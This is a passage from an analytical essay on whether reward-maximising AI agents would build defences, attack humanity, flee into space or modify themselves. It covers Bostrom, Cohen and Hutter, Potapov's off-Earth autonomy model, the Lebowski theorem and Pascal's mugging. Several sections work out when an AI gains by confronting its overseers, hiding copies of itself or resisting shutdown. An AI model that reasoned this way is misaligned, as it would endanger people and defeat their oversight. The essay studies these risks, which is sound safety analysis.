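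An agent that already receives the maximum reward gives up nothing by spending energy it has no other use for on defence, so any reduction in risk justifies the work. This holds even if the agent discounts future reward. A discount factor of 0.9 shrinks the benefit of a comet shield that takes 200 steps to build to less than a billionth of its undiscounted value, but that is still more than zero, so the agent builds the shield if the energy would otherwise go unused.

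Cohen's reply to the podcast host is about this case. The designers could try to discourage energy use by subtracting from the reward for each joule the agent uses. That penalty would restrain the agent only while it affected the reward the agent received, and an agent that can set its own reward has no reason to keep the penalty.

An agent may avoid a precaution that creates new risks, even when energy is not a constraint. In another exchange, one of the hosts asked Cohen why an agent sophisticated enough to build a comet defence system wouldn't alter its own code. Cohen answered that once the agent was at least 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ sure of getting maximum reward for ever, untried actions would become less attractive, because something might go wrong with its ability to act. The other host compared this kind of self-modification to performing brain surgery on yourself.

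The same reasoning applies to comet defences. Suppose an agent has a one-in-ten-billion chance of losing its channel to a comet. It could eliminate that risk by launching a rocket, but the rocket has a one-in-a-billion chance of crashing into the agent's computer. Launching would increase the agent's overall risk tenfold, so it should leave the comet alone. As the hazard gets smaller, fewer actions are safe enough to be worth taking.

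Cohen's later wording allows for this. Cohen (2026) says in the abstract of a University of Maryland talk, *The loss of control of AI*, that reinforcement learning agents have an incentive to secure complete control over their reward "if they can confidently do so".

The risk of a crash rules out launching that rocket, but the agent might still use the energy. It could test the rocket, simulate the launch a million times, or move the launch site further from the computer. Bostrom similarly argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI that couldn't think of any further way to reduce its risks could still build more computing hardware to help it look for one. The agent would stop only if every available action, including more testing and more thinking, added at least as much risk as it removed. It might reach that point, but nobody has shown that it would do so before using an enormous amount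 of energy.

If people can still switch an agent off, the most obvious new risk of taking extreme precautions is that somebody notices them. A data-centre program that began ordering parts for a comet shield would alarm its owners, and the chance of a shutdown would far exceed any chance of a comet. It would also have to pay for the parts. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, objected that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising. This objection holds while people control the electricity. But the fortress claim, like Bostrom's argument, is about an agent already too powerful for anyone to stop, which wouldn't need anyone to pay its bill.

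### Dividing a budget

An agent that needs energy only for defence still has to choose what to defend against, because any energy it puts into a comet shield isn't available for keeping people away from the camera.

Suppose an agent faces a near threat with a hazard of 1 in 100 and a remote threat with a hazard of 1 in a billion. As before, each unit spent on a threat divides its hazard by e. The agent allocates its budget to minimise the total hazard.

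| Budget | Spent on the near threat | Spent on the remote threat | Total hazard left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 16.1 | 16.1 | 0 | 1 in 500 million |
| 20 | 18.1 | 1.9 | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 30 | 23.1 | 6.9 | 1 in 500 billion |

Each unit of spending removes a fixed share of the remaining hazard it targets, so it reduces the total hazard most when spent on the larger one. The agent therefore spends nothing on the remote threat until it has reduced the near one to the same level, which takes ln(10,000,000), or about 16.1, units. It then splits further spending equally between the two.

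An agent with modest means would ignore asteroids because it would have more pressing uses for its energy. Its owners would be a much more pressing danger than any asteroid, at least if it had already started to tamper with its reward. Its priorities would look sensible to an observer, but we couldn't conclude from them that it would still ignore asteroids if it had a thousand times as much energy.

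There may also be many remote threats. If there are a thousand, each with a hazard of 1 in a billion, the near threat still gets the first 16 units, but each further unit is split among all 1,001 threats. An agent with a budget of 1,016 units would spend about 999 of them on remote threats. With enough energy, most of an agent's precautions could be against things that will almost certainly never happen.

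This all assumes that each added protection keeps cutting the risk by the same proportion, which is a generous assumption. It can hold for backup copies if they fail independently. If each copy has a one-in-ten chance of failing, two copies leave a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing everything, and three leave one in a thousand. But copies in the same building can all burn in the same fire, and copies of the same program share the same bugs. Beyond some point, another copy of the usual kind reduces the risk by almost nothing, and the agent needs a different kind of protection. Cohen and Hutter's "always" requires that the agent can always find another kind. That may well be true in a world as complicated as ours, but they assert it without deriving it.

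### Goals that look finished

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that avoiding the problem by giving an AI a modest goal is harder than it sounds. He uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for cases where an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for achieving some goal, and so prevents humanity from realising its potential. In one of his examples, an AI that has to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, converts the solar system into computing hardware, including the people who wanted to know the answer.

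A mathematical problem of unknown difficulty is an open-ended task, but Bostrom also considers an AI that only has to make a million paperclips. If the goal is to make *at least* a million, he thinks the AI will carry on after the millionth, because it can't be completely certain that it has made enough. If the goal is to make *exactly* a million, it will stop there and keep recounting them, like his earlier agent with 32 paperclips. It can also inspect each one for defects and build more computers to look for obscure ways in which it might have failed, such as having imagined making the paperclips or having false memories of doing so. A target range of 999,000 to 1,001,000 makes no difference, since the AI can't be certain of having hit the range either. The argument doesn't depend on the number, and *Superintelligence 12* makes the same point about an agent that wants ten paperclips.

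Bostrom's reason is that a sensible agent "would never assign exactly zero probability" to the possibility that it hasn't yet achieved its goal. The argument also works only if checking has almost no downside. If the agent is already 99.9% sure that it has made its ten paperclips, no amount of checking can raise its chance of success by more than 0.1 percentage points, so almost any real downside would outweigh the benefit.

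A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* imagined an agent whose goal is to make exactly ten paperclips, with no deadline. It is in a room with people, any of whom might stop it, so it might reason that it is safer to take over the planet first. Much later, when the universe is running out of usable energy, a heavily armoured factory whose design the agent has checked repeatedly makes the ten paperclips and shuts down permanently. The commenter admitted that taking over first might not be the safer choice. For this task it almost certainly isn't, because bending ten pieces of wire takes a minute, and trying to take over the planet is far more likely to get the agent switched off. The story is more convincing for a task that takes decades, because people would have many chances to interfere.

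In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why a limited goal can lead to unlimited effort. His example comes from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. In Soares's version, Mickey programs the broom to estimate the expected score of each action and pick one with a high score. The broom scores for a full cauldron and gets nothing extra for more water, so it has no direct reason to overfill it.

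The program maximises the *expected* score, so although the score has a maximum, the broom can always gain a little by becoming more certain of reaching it. If the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has spare resources, it will look for ways to use them to raise that probability. It keeps fetching water because there might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

Soares says Mickey made two mistakes. He told the broom to maximise its expected score, and he left other things he cared about out of that score. Because of the second mistake, the broom loses nothing by adding extra buckets. If it lost 0.01 points for each bucket it spilled on the floor, it would stop once the chance that the cauldron was full reached 99.9%, because all further buckets together could gain it at most 0.001 points. Small penalties can therefore be very effective against this kind of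 excess, but the broom could still take any precaution Mickey hadn't thought to penalise.

The broom also needs time and computing power to think of precautions. Soares calls his program's search "sorta-argmax" because the broom may not have time to evaluate every action and may have to settle for a fairly good one. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* made a related objection, citing the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people choose something good enough and move on to the next problem instead of optimising. A busy agent might well never consider a one-in-a-billion threat. It might also be unable to measure the benefit of guarding against one, since an agent that estimates the value of its plans to within 0.1% can't tell a 99.9999% chance of success from a 99.99999% chance. These limits would restrain many real systems, but they are weaker for an agent that has finished its task,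 because it can use its spare resources to think of more precautions.

In a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher admitted that he didn't know what to make of Bostrom's examples. Bostrom seemed to him to think that the risks remained significant however far-fetched the possibilities were. Danaher allowed that this might be right, since outlandish possibilities might become probable with an advanced AI, but he couldn't say what standard of plausibility to apply. Bostrom's argument isn't weakened if the agent's own doubts are far-fetched. The agent almost certainly hasn't imagined its paperclips, but if checking uses nothing it needs for anything else, checking is worthwhile at any probability above zero. Danaher's question is harder to answer about the agent's circumstances, because Bostrom has to assume an AI so powerful that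 checking really does use nothing it needs elsewhere, and one that compares expected values exactly enough to act on the tiniest difference.

Bostrom applies the same argument to a reward maximiser. He imagines an AI that aims to maximise its discounted future reward, and that seizes control of the reward mechanism and holds the signal at its maximum. Bostrom argues that this goal doesn't limit itself, since even a drug addict takes steps to secure the next supply. Holding the signal there takes very little of the AI's time or intelligence, and it can use the rest to make the signal larger, to make it last longer, or to reduce the risk of an interruption, for example by adding another backup system. He concludes that the AI would expand without limit. Cohen and Hutter made essentially the same claim, the fortress claim, eight years later.

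The reward maximiser has much more to gain than the broom from removing the remaining risk. A broom that is 99.9% sure its cauldron is full can gain at most a thousandth of the value of one full cauldron. An agent that is 99.9% sure of receiving a million steps of reward, and would otherwise receive nothing, can still gain the equivalent of 1,000 steps.

Capping an agent's reward may even increase the amount it spends on defence. For example, an agent might have 100 units of energy to divide between producing reward and protecting its reward channel. Each unit put into production earns a reward of 1 per step, and each unit put into protection divides the risk of losing the channel at each step, initially one in a million, by e. With a discount factor of 0.999999, the agent does best by putting about 4.5 units into protection and the rest into production. If its reward is capped at 1 per step,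 production needs only one unit, and the agent puts the other 99 into protection because it has no other use for them. An agent that doesn't discount puts 99 units into protection with or without the cap.

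## Would it attack, leave, or change itself?

Besides building a fortress, an agent that has seized its own reward button could destroy anyone who might take the button back, carry it to a place where nobody will look, or rewrite its own software so that it no longer needs to protect anything. A reward maximiser would choose whichever plan it expected to yield the most reward. These plans would have very different consequences for people on Earth.

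### A button in intergalactic space

Suppose an agent receives a reward whenever someone presses a button, and it has just taken control of the button. The case for leaving is that this agent needs very little. Land, factories and people matter to it only if they affect the button. It could strip itself down to the button, a power supply and just enough hardware to keep pressing, load them onto a spacecraft, and set off for the empty space between galaxies.

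If the agent left, nobody would have much reason to follow it, and pressing a button takes so little energy that it might outlast the stars. A million tonnes of hydrogen, fused with perfect efficiency, would supply one watt for about 20 quadrillion years, while the longest-lived stars last roughly ten trillion. Attacking humanity would put that future at risk for things the agent doesn't want. If people were dangerous to it before it could leave, it could keep the button and carry on doing its job, giving them no reason to interfere.

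The case for attacking is that the agent should remove any rival with more than a one in ten million chance of taking the button. Winning would also give the agent control of everything it could ever reach, including far more energy than it could carry on a spacecraft.

Comparisons with companies or people are weak evidence about whether the button-presser would leave. Leaving sounds odd as general advice, because a company that dominates its market rarely does better by abandoning it to weaker competitors and starting again somewhere unknown with a fraction of its assets. But a company wants what the market contains, while the button-presser already has the only thing it wants.

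### Risk against risk

Both sides of this argument agree that the agent should leave or fight depending on which gives it the smaller chance of losing the button. If a rival has a one-in-ten-million chance of taking the button, the agent should attack only if the attack is less likely than that to end in disaster.

The answer depends entirely on numbers for which nobody has good estimates. In the invented cases below, the two reward columns show how much reward the agent collects if it keeps the button, where 1 is the reward from a full life in space.

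| Case | Risk if it leaves | Risk if it fights | Reward after leaving | Reward after winning | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 | leave |
| B | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 | fight |
| C | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 | 2 | fight |

In case A, fighting is 100,000 times as dangerous as leaving. Case B reflects the best objection to leaving, which is that humans are a threat because of what they might build. They are slow and easy to beat compared with a superintelligence, but they have already built one and could build another after the first leaves. If there is an even chance that they do, and a one-in-ten chance that the second superintelligence then finds the spacecraft and takes it apart, the risk of leaving is one in 20. People who find the case for attacking obvious usually have something like case B in mind.

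A newcomer with ordinary ambitions would probably ignore the spacecraft, because a small, cold object between galaxies contains very little energy compared with a star, and finding it might use more energy than it holds. But if the newcomer also thought it had to eliminate any rival with a 0.00001% chance of harming it, it would have a reason to hunt for the spacecraft. The case for attacking is therefore more convincing in a universe where other agents accept it too.

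The two risks also tend to rise and fall together. An agent that can build and launch an intergalactic spacecraft without its owners stopping it probably already has an advantage over them, which makes a fight less dangerous too. Leaving looks best to an agent that is strong enough to escape but not to be confident of winning a fight. This might be the case if many weaker or more specialised AI systems were guarding Earth's resources.

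An agent could also hide on Earth. Suppose an AI's only goal is to compute 1 + 1. It gets 2 but can never be completely certain, and it expects its owners to give it a different goal soon. It could hide copies of itself around the world to keep checking. People might never find the copies, but the original AI would be just as clever as they are and might track them down once it had a new goal. The copies therefore have a reason to sabotage the original and then take control. A button-presser that leaves Earth faces the same problem if its owners keep a backup. The discussion under *Reward Button Alignment* also considers an agent that might send out modified copies to gather resources and power, but assumes that physical security and cybersecurity would stop them.

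### More energy and a faster clock

Leaving and fighting carry the same risks in case C as in case A, but winning a fight doubles the reward. The agent expects 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 from fighting and almost exactly 1 from leaving, so it fights. A gain of slightly more than 1% would be enough to outweigh the 1% risk of losing.

Advocates of leaving reply that the agent could estimate how much energy it needs to press the button until the end of the universe, take that much, and go. But there may be no such amount, because the "end of the universe" usually means the point at which usable energy runs out, and an agent that has stored more energy reaches that point later. Physicists don't know how the universe will end. If the agent takes seriously even one theory on which extra resources would give it more time, it has a reason to gather resources now and study the physics later.

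This applies only to an agent whose horizon is longer than its fuel would last. With a discount factor of 0.999999 and one step per second, rewards more than a few months away count for almost nothing. Twenty quadrillion years of fuel would last far beyond such an agent's horizon, so it would choose between leaving and fighting based only on which is riskier.

An undiscounted agent might also want to think faster. If it receives a reward at each step of its operation, doubling its clock speed doubles the number of rewards it receives per year. A small battery in deep space gives it a long life, but not necessarily the largest total reward. Running faster takes more power, and the agent might have to expand to get it.

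The clock-speed argument is weaker than it first appears, because energy limits the number of steps an agent can run. If each step uses the same amount of energy, a given store of fuel powers the same number of steps at any speed, and a faster agent finishes them sooner.

Getting through its steps sooner does make remote threats less important to the agent. Suppose it has fuel for a billion steps and an asteroid has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying it each year. At one step per second, the fuel lasts about 32 years, and the risk over that time is about 3 in 100,000. At a million steps per second, the fuel lasts about 17 minutes, and the risk falls to about 3 in 100 billion. Speed protects the agent against asteroids better than most shields would, and an agent that measures time in its own steps doesn't need to survive for many years. Real computers usually waste more energy per step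 when they run faster, which would limit how much the agent gained by speeding up, and it would still want more fuel.

If its designers instead tied the reward to outside time, say one unit per second, a faster clock would not increase its reward. It would have to survive 32 years to collect 32 years' worth of reward.

### Leaving by stages

The spacecraft story doesn't explain how the agent gets a spacecraft. In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) argues that the prospect of leaving would give an AI a reason to cooperate with people for a long time before it left.

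This paper is about a capable AI with long-term ambitions, not one that has seized a reward button. The AI needs energy, computing power and factories, and people can still shut it down. Potapov thinks much of the debate about conflict assumes that such an AI would have to control Earth to get what it needs. A machine civilisation doesn't need air or mild temperatures, so other places might suit it better. His main example is Mars, which has carbon, hydrogen and oxygen in its carbon dioxide and water ice, as well as useful minerals and possibly nuclear fuel.

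Potapov starts from a model by Saklakov in which an AI faces a fixed probability p of shutdown at each step while it remains under human control. The AI can remove that risk by confronting people, at a one-time loss C. The model combines p, C and the discount factor γ into Δ, the AI's incentive to confront people. If Δ is negative, peaceful coexistence can be stable. If Δ is zero or positive, people who understand the AI's incentives have a reason to shut it down first, which gives the AI even more reason to act first.

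The prospect of leaving makes these quantities change over time:

- The shutdown probability p falls as the AI moves its computers, factories and power supplies off Earth.
- The cost of confrontation C is high at first, because a war would cut the AI off from precision parts that it can't yet make.
- The reward r that the AI earns per step is higher while it cooperates, because it keeps access to Earth's economy.
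- A high γ, which normally strengthens the case for confrontation, can also favour patience, because an early fight could ruin a very long future.

Potapov concludes from this that Δ would be negative in more situations than if Earth were the only option. The argument is qualitative. He says one could formalise it by adding a variable for the AI's dependence on Earth, but he doesn't do so.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on timing. It uses invented numbers and the earlier formula for the reward lost to a hazard. Suppose the AI receives a reward of 1 per step and has a discount factor of 0.999, so it would expect a total of 1,000 if nobody could shut it down. While people control it, they shut it down with probability 0.01 at each step. Confrontation subtracts 500 from its expected reward, about as much as an even chance of losing everything.

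- Staying under human control for ever: about 91
- Confronting people immediately: 500
- Cooperating for 50 steps and then becoming independent: about 614
- Cooperating for 100 steps and then becoming independent: about 392

In this example, the AI prefers to cooperate if it can become independent within about 72 steps, and to fight if it would take longer. Potapov estimates that becoming independent would actually take several decades to a century, even with much better robots, so the AI would have to survive a long period of dependence.

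People's behaviour matters at least as much as the timetable. If they shut the AI down with probability 0.001 per step instead of 0.01, cooperating for 1,000 steps is worth about 568, which is still better than confrontation. Owners who are more likely to shut the AI down make waiting more dangerous for it and an early attack more attractive. Potapov acknowledges that people may be unable to convince the AI that they will keep cooperating, and that the AI may be unable to prove that it won't take over when it gets the chance. He hopes that expecting early cooperation would make people less inclined to strike first.

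It is less clear what the AI would do once it is independent. Potapov doesn't claim that it would be benevolent, but he argues that it would have lost most of its reasons to fight, since people could no longer shut it down and it wouldn't need Earth's resources. But the AI would also have less to lose from a war, since it would no longer need Earth's factories. The result depends on whether the danger from people falls faster than what the AI would lose by removing them.

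By the earlier arithmetic, an agent with a discount factor of 0.999 would hardly find it worth going to war over a leftover risk of one in a million per step, but an agent with a discount factor of 0.999999 easily could. Potapov's argument therefore gives good reason to expect some ambitious agents to cooperate early on, but much less reason to expect an extremely patient one to remain peaceful.

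The paper also briefly discusses reward tampering. Potapov calls the effect of off-Earth expansion on tampering ambiguous. The AI would have less reason to start a conflict on Earth, but people would supervise it less closely, so they would depend more on having designed its training and oversight well.

### The Lebowski theorem

An agent might not need to attack anyone or leave Earth if it can get what it wants by changing itself. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposed the "Lebowski theorem", an unproven claim that a superintelligent AI won't bother with any task harder than hacking its own reward function. The name comes from the easygoing hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*.

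*The Lebowski Theorem* is part of a series that restates arguments against AI catastrophe as charitably as possible. It presents the argument that an AI clever enough to kill everybody as a step towards making paperclips would find it easier to do something like bribe a person to change its source code. Harmless wireheading would then be the most likely way for an advanced AI to go wrong.

The paperclip example works only if the AI is a reward maximiser. An AI that wants more paperclips to exist would reject a plan to have a bribed programmer change its code, because it would predict that it would make fewer paperclips afterwards. The blue-painting robot didn't hold a screen to its camera for the same reason.

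A reward maximiser avoids effort only when it would reduce its reward, but the theorem treats effort as something the agent dislikes in itself. After the easy hack, the agent may have a lot of unused capacity, and guarding the hacked reward still has some value to it.

A more careful version of the argument is that an AI must first be trained to become superintelligent, and a system that finds an easy way to hack its reward during training has no further reason to get better at anything else. On this view, hackable rewards make AI somewhat safer, because systems tend to get stuck in harmless tampering before they become dangerous.

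If researchers make rewards harder to hack, or make AI systems uninterested in hacking them, they may remove a limit on how capable those systems become. Moderate progress in safety could then be more dangerous than very little, because the protections would stop a mediocre system from tampering with its reward but not a brilliant one.

Critics reply that a hacked reward still needs defending. An agent that cares about keeping its reward has a reason to stop its operators from shutting it down, and perhaps to take control of everything that might interfere. If the agent doesn't care, the operators will find it useless, switch it off, and try another design. People build AI systems to do useful work, so engineers will secure any reward channel that their systems keep hacking, whether or not safety researchers help them.

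Repeated attempts of this kind would also filter out systems that tampered harmlessly, since the builders would discard each one and continue with a system that either didn't tamper or hid its tampering. So the valve might delay a dangerous system, but it's hard to see how it would prevent one for long. It would be most useful if a weak, short-sighted system tampered in plain view and the builders treated that as a warning instead of just fixing the flaw it exploited.

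Some recent proposals would deliberately use an AI's wish for reward. *The Case for Satiating Cheaply Satisfied AI Preferences* argues that developers should consider giving an AI what it wants if doing so takes few resources and the AI hasn't been caught behaving dangerously, because refusing needlessly can turn a cooperative situation into a hostile one. It names reward-seeking as a leading example of a preference that takes few resources to satisfy. It adds the conditions that satisfying the preference shouldn't make the AI less useful or substantially risk giving it more ambitious unwanted goals.

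*Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a proposal that resembles the safety valve in some ways. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers would shape which motives for reward hacking are prominent in the model, so that if it does learn to hack, it is less likely to generalise dangerously.

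People could also reward an agent for staying instead of attacking or leaving, which should appeal to one that cares only about its next few rewards. A very patient agent would care whether people will still be rewarding it in a million years. They can't guarantee that, and even a small chance that the rewards will stop could matter more to the agent than all the rewards it has received so far.

### Editing expectations instead of reward

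An agent that is willing to rewrite its reward might also rewrite its expectations. It guards the reward channel only because it expects that it might lose the channel. Instead of taking over the universe to prevent that, it could much more easily edit its software to predict with complete certainty that the reward will continue for ever.

A competent agent would decline to edit itself to feel certain that its reward is safe, because it would judge the edit by its present expectations. Suppose it has a million steps of reward ahead and a 1% chance of losing all of it, so its expected total is 990,000. It can foresee that after the edit it would stop guarding the reward channel, raising the chance of loss to 10%. By its present expectations, the edit therefore lowers the total to 900,000, even though it would expect the full million once edited.

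A reward maximiser would also hack its reward if it expected more reward from doing so. An agent that earns 0.6 per step would go ahead with a hack that it predicts will give it 1 at every step, because it doesn't use its old reward function to judge the new rewards. A utility maximiser does use its present utility function to judge a change to that function, so it would normally reject both edits.

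This reasoning assumes that the agent understands which software it is editing. An agent might not recognise that a program it observes is its own. It notices that it tends to do well when a particular number in the program is large, so it changes the program to keep that number large permanently. If the number was the measured reward, the agent can still tell a future with reward from one in which somebody has switched it off. If the number was its estimate of how good each action is, the agent has accidentally disabled itself, because every action now looks equally good and it has no reason to guard anything.

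Some people expect an advanced agent to end up in a similar state anyway. It would start by pressing the button, then solder the wires together because the button could rust. From there it would move on to the pin on the chip, the memory cells behind the pin, and the circuit that adds up rewards over time. There it might find a way to register the equivalent of an eternity of reward in an instant, which would leave it with nothing to wait for or protect.

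Whether it would change itself depends on what it maximises. A strict reward maximiser tries to receive rewards at future steps, so it gains nothing from writing a huge number into a record of past rewards. An agent that maximises the recorded total would write the number in. That edit could make some agents harmless, but others could set the total to the largest number their memory can hold and then seek more memory without limit, including memory they could make out of things that aren't yet computers.

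The scale on which designers measure reward also matters. Suppose pressing the button only brings relief, with a reward of 0 while it is down and −1 while it is up. If the agent counts being switched off as 0 for ever, it does exactly as well by being destroyed today as by pressing the button for ever. It would still want to avoid losing the button while it was running, but the simplest way to guarantee that would be to switch itself off.

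### The agent that wants current in a wire

A final thought experiment combines self-modification with a goal in the physical world. During training, a current flows through a certain wire whenever the AI receives a reward, and the AI develops the goal of maximising that current. It also has a detailed model of its own hardware.

This agent is a utility maximiser in the terms used here, because it cares about a physical quantity rather than a signal. Editing its beliefs or memory wouldn't help it, because that wouldn't put current in the wire. If the agent is patient, its best plan is to seize and store as much energy as it can, then feed it slowly through the wire for as long as possible.

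A short-sighted agent might destroy itself instead. Suppose it can either send a surge through the wire that gives 1,000 units of reward but burns out the whole machine, or keep a steady current that gives 1 unit per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the steady current is worth 100 units, so the agent chooses the surge. With a discount factor of 0.9999, it is worth 10,000, so the agent protects the wire. The agent might also burn itself out by mistake if it gained access to its own circuits before it had learned to think about the distant future.

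Self-destruction wouldn't necessarily end the danger. If the AI could write programs on an outside computer before it had access to its own circuits, it might create a second AI whose goal was to keep current flowing in the first one's wire. The first could then burn itself out, and the second would recover its circuit boards from the rubbish, repair them, and use everything it could reach to power and protect them. Even without a second AI, other developers would probably build a similar system before long, unless the failure frightened them into stopping.

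This agent would end harmlessly only if it were short-sighted or confused at the right moment and had no chance to create a successor beforehand. That could happen by luck, but it's unlikely.

| Scenario | What it varies | Assumption on which the answer turns |
|---|---|---|
| Button in intergalactic space | Distance from rivals | Nothing left behind will ever find the agent and want to stop it |
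| Rival with a 0.00001% chance of taking the button | Risk of leaving against risk of fighting | The attack is less dangerous to the agent than the rival is |
| Finite energy | How much reward a winner could collect | The agent cares about rewards later than its own fuel would last |
| Faster clock | Steps per second | Reward comes with each of the agent's own steps, not with outside time |
| Potapov's off-Earth autonomy | Dependence on people over time | The agent can become independent before people are likely to shut it down |
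| Lebowski theorem and safety valve | How easily the agent can hack its reward | The agent doesn't care about keeping the reward after the hack |
| Edited expectations | Which part of itself the agent rewrites | The agent foresees the effects of the edit and judges them by its present expectations |
| Current in a wire | How far ahead the agent looks | The agent is patient, or creates a successor that is |

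## Should a rational agent act on probabilities this small?

An agent that maximises expected reward has to take every probability above zero into account, because it multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Most people instead treat very small probabilities as zero. If they are right to, the agent builds its fortress around the camera because it follows a bad rule, and engineers might build agents that follow a better one. Decision theorists, who study how to choose under uncertainty, disagree about whether people are right, and they have mostly argued using cases much stranger than asteroid strikes.

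### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs any finite pleasure. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) posed a similar problem with finite stakes. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

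The stranger is almost certainly lying. But in the formal theory of learning behind AIXI, the probability of a hypothesis depends on the length of the program needed to describe it, and a very short program can describe a gigantic number. The size of the threat can therefore grow much faster than its probability shrinks. A person would laugh and walk away, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI that calculated this way would let the threat override everything else.

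*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to buy Pascal's wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger first promises to bring back double the money tomorrow, then ten times as much. Pascal refuses both times, putting the chance that the man would keep his promise at perhaps one in a thousand. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money, Pascal lowers his estimate because he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres.

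The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and asks how likely it is that he would keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. That offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, and the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over.

If Pascal made a mistake, it was settling on a probability before he heard what the mugger promised. As long as his estimate fell as fast as the offers rose, raising the offer couldn't persuade him. He had also told the mugger that he valued happy days without limit, didn't discount the future and wasn't averse to risk.

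An agent could resist Yudkowsky's mugger by committing in advance to ignore all blackmail. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that this doesn't help with Bostrom's version, where the mugger offers a trade. It wouldn't help with asteroids either, since ignoring threats has no effect on whether an asteroid arrives.

### Fanaticism and its alternatives

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view behind Pascal's decision. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it roughly as the view that, for any sure gain, however good, and any probability above zero, however tiny, some finite prize is so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the sure gain.

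In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on preventing one death from malaria for certain or on research into running human minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. It has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive too, but he doesn't much trust our intuitions about small probabilities. He cites one study in which people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

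The simplest argument for fanaticism uses a series of trades. In the version from Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Then he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems too good to refuse. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

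Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has to accept one of three unattractive positions:

- Reckless theories favour giving up any sure gain for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize, which is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Timid theories allow someone to refuse one of the swaps, and so to pass up an arbitrarily large gain in order to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
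- Non-transitive theories can approve of every swap and still deny that the last ticket is better than the first.

They mostly leave the non-transitive theories aside. Wilkinson argues that timid theories have worse consequences than fanaticism. Suppose that no prize at odds of one in a billion is better than saving ten lives for sure. If some prize at those odds is better than saving *one* life for sure, then multiplying both the prize and the lives saved by ten reverses the comparison, although its structure hasn't changed. If no prize at those odds is better than even the smallest sure benefit, then there must be two almost identical probabilities, somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, such that an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

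Recklessness has its own difficulties. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless agents prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff. This is a problem for a reward maximiser that doesn't discount future reward and has no final step. With a hazard of one in a million per step, it expects a total reward of a million. If it thinks an experiment has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of removing the hazard for ever, the experiment has an infinite expected total, and the agent would risk the whole million on it. If it thinks every option carries some such chance, all its options have infinite expected totals, and it can no longer rank them by expected reward.

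Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some of the arguments for fanaticism count only against the less plausible moderate theories, and that others raise difficulties for fanatics too. He compares decision theories with classical mechanics, which works well for ordinary objects but breaks down at extreme sizes and speeds.

A traditional defence of maximising expected value is that gains and losses average out over many similar choices. The philosopher Bradley Monton replies that people live only once, and too briefly for very unlikely bets to pay off. Wilkinson thinks this has some force for choices about one's own life, but less for moral choices, because so many people make them. Monton's reply works for an agent guarding its reward channel even if the agent could run for billions of years, because losing the channel ends the series of bets and leaves no later wins to make up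 for the loss.

Wilkinson's argument is also about moral value. He accepts that scaling up the stakes can reasonably change a choice about dollars or apples, because the hundredth apple may be worth less than the first. Reward is more like apples, because an agent's designers choose the reward numbers and can build the agent so that it doesn't treat ten units as ten times as good as one. Such an agent needn't be irrational, even if Wilkinson is right about saving lives.

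### When the total has a maximum

The mugger's offer works only if he can promise an enormous prize. Capping the reward at 1 per step doesn't prevent this, because he can promise more steps. Suppose he asks an agent for one step's reward and promises to keep its reward channel working for an extra 1,000 quadrillion steps. The agent puts the chance that he will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion, as Pascal did.

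| Discount factor | Most the promise could be worth | Expected gain | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10¹⁸ | 100 | yes |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | no |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10⁻¹⁵ | no |

If the reward at each step is capped and the discount factor is below 1, the agent's total reward has a maximum, so the mugger can't make his offer attractive by adding zeros to the reward he promises. Replacing the discount factor with a fixed final step has the same effect. These agents aren't fanatical about reward, and they can refuse the mugger while still maximising expected reward.

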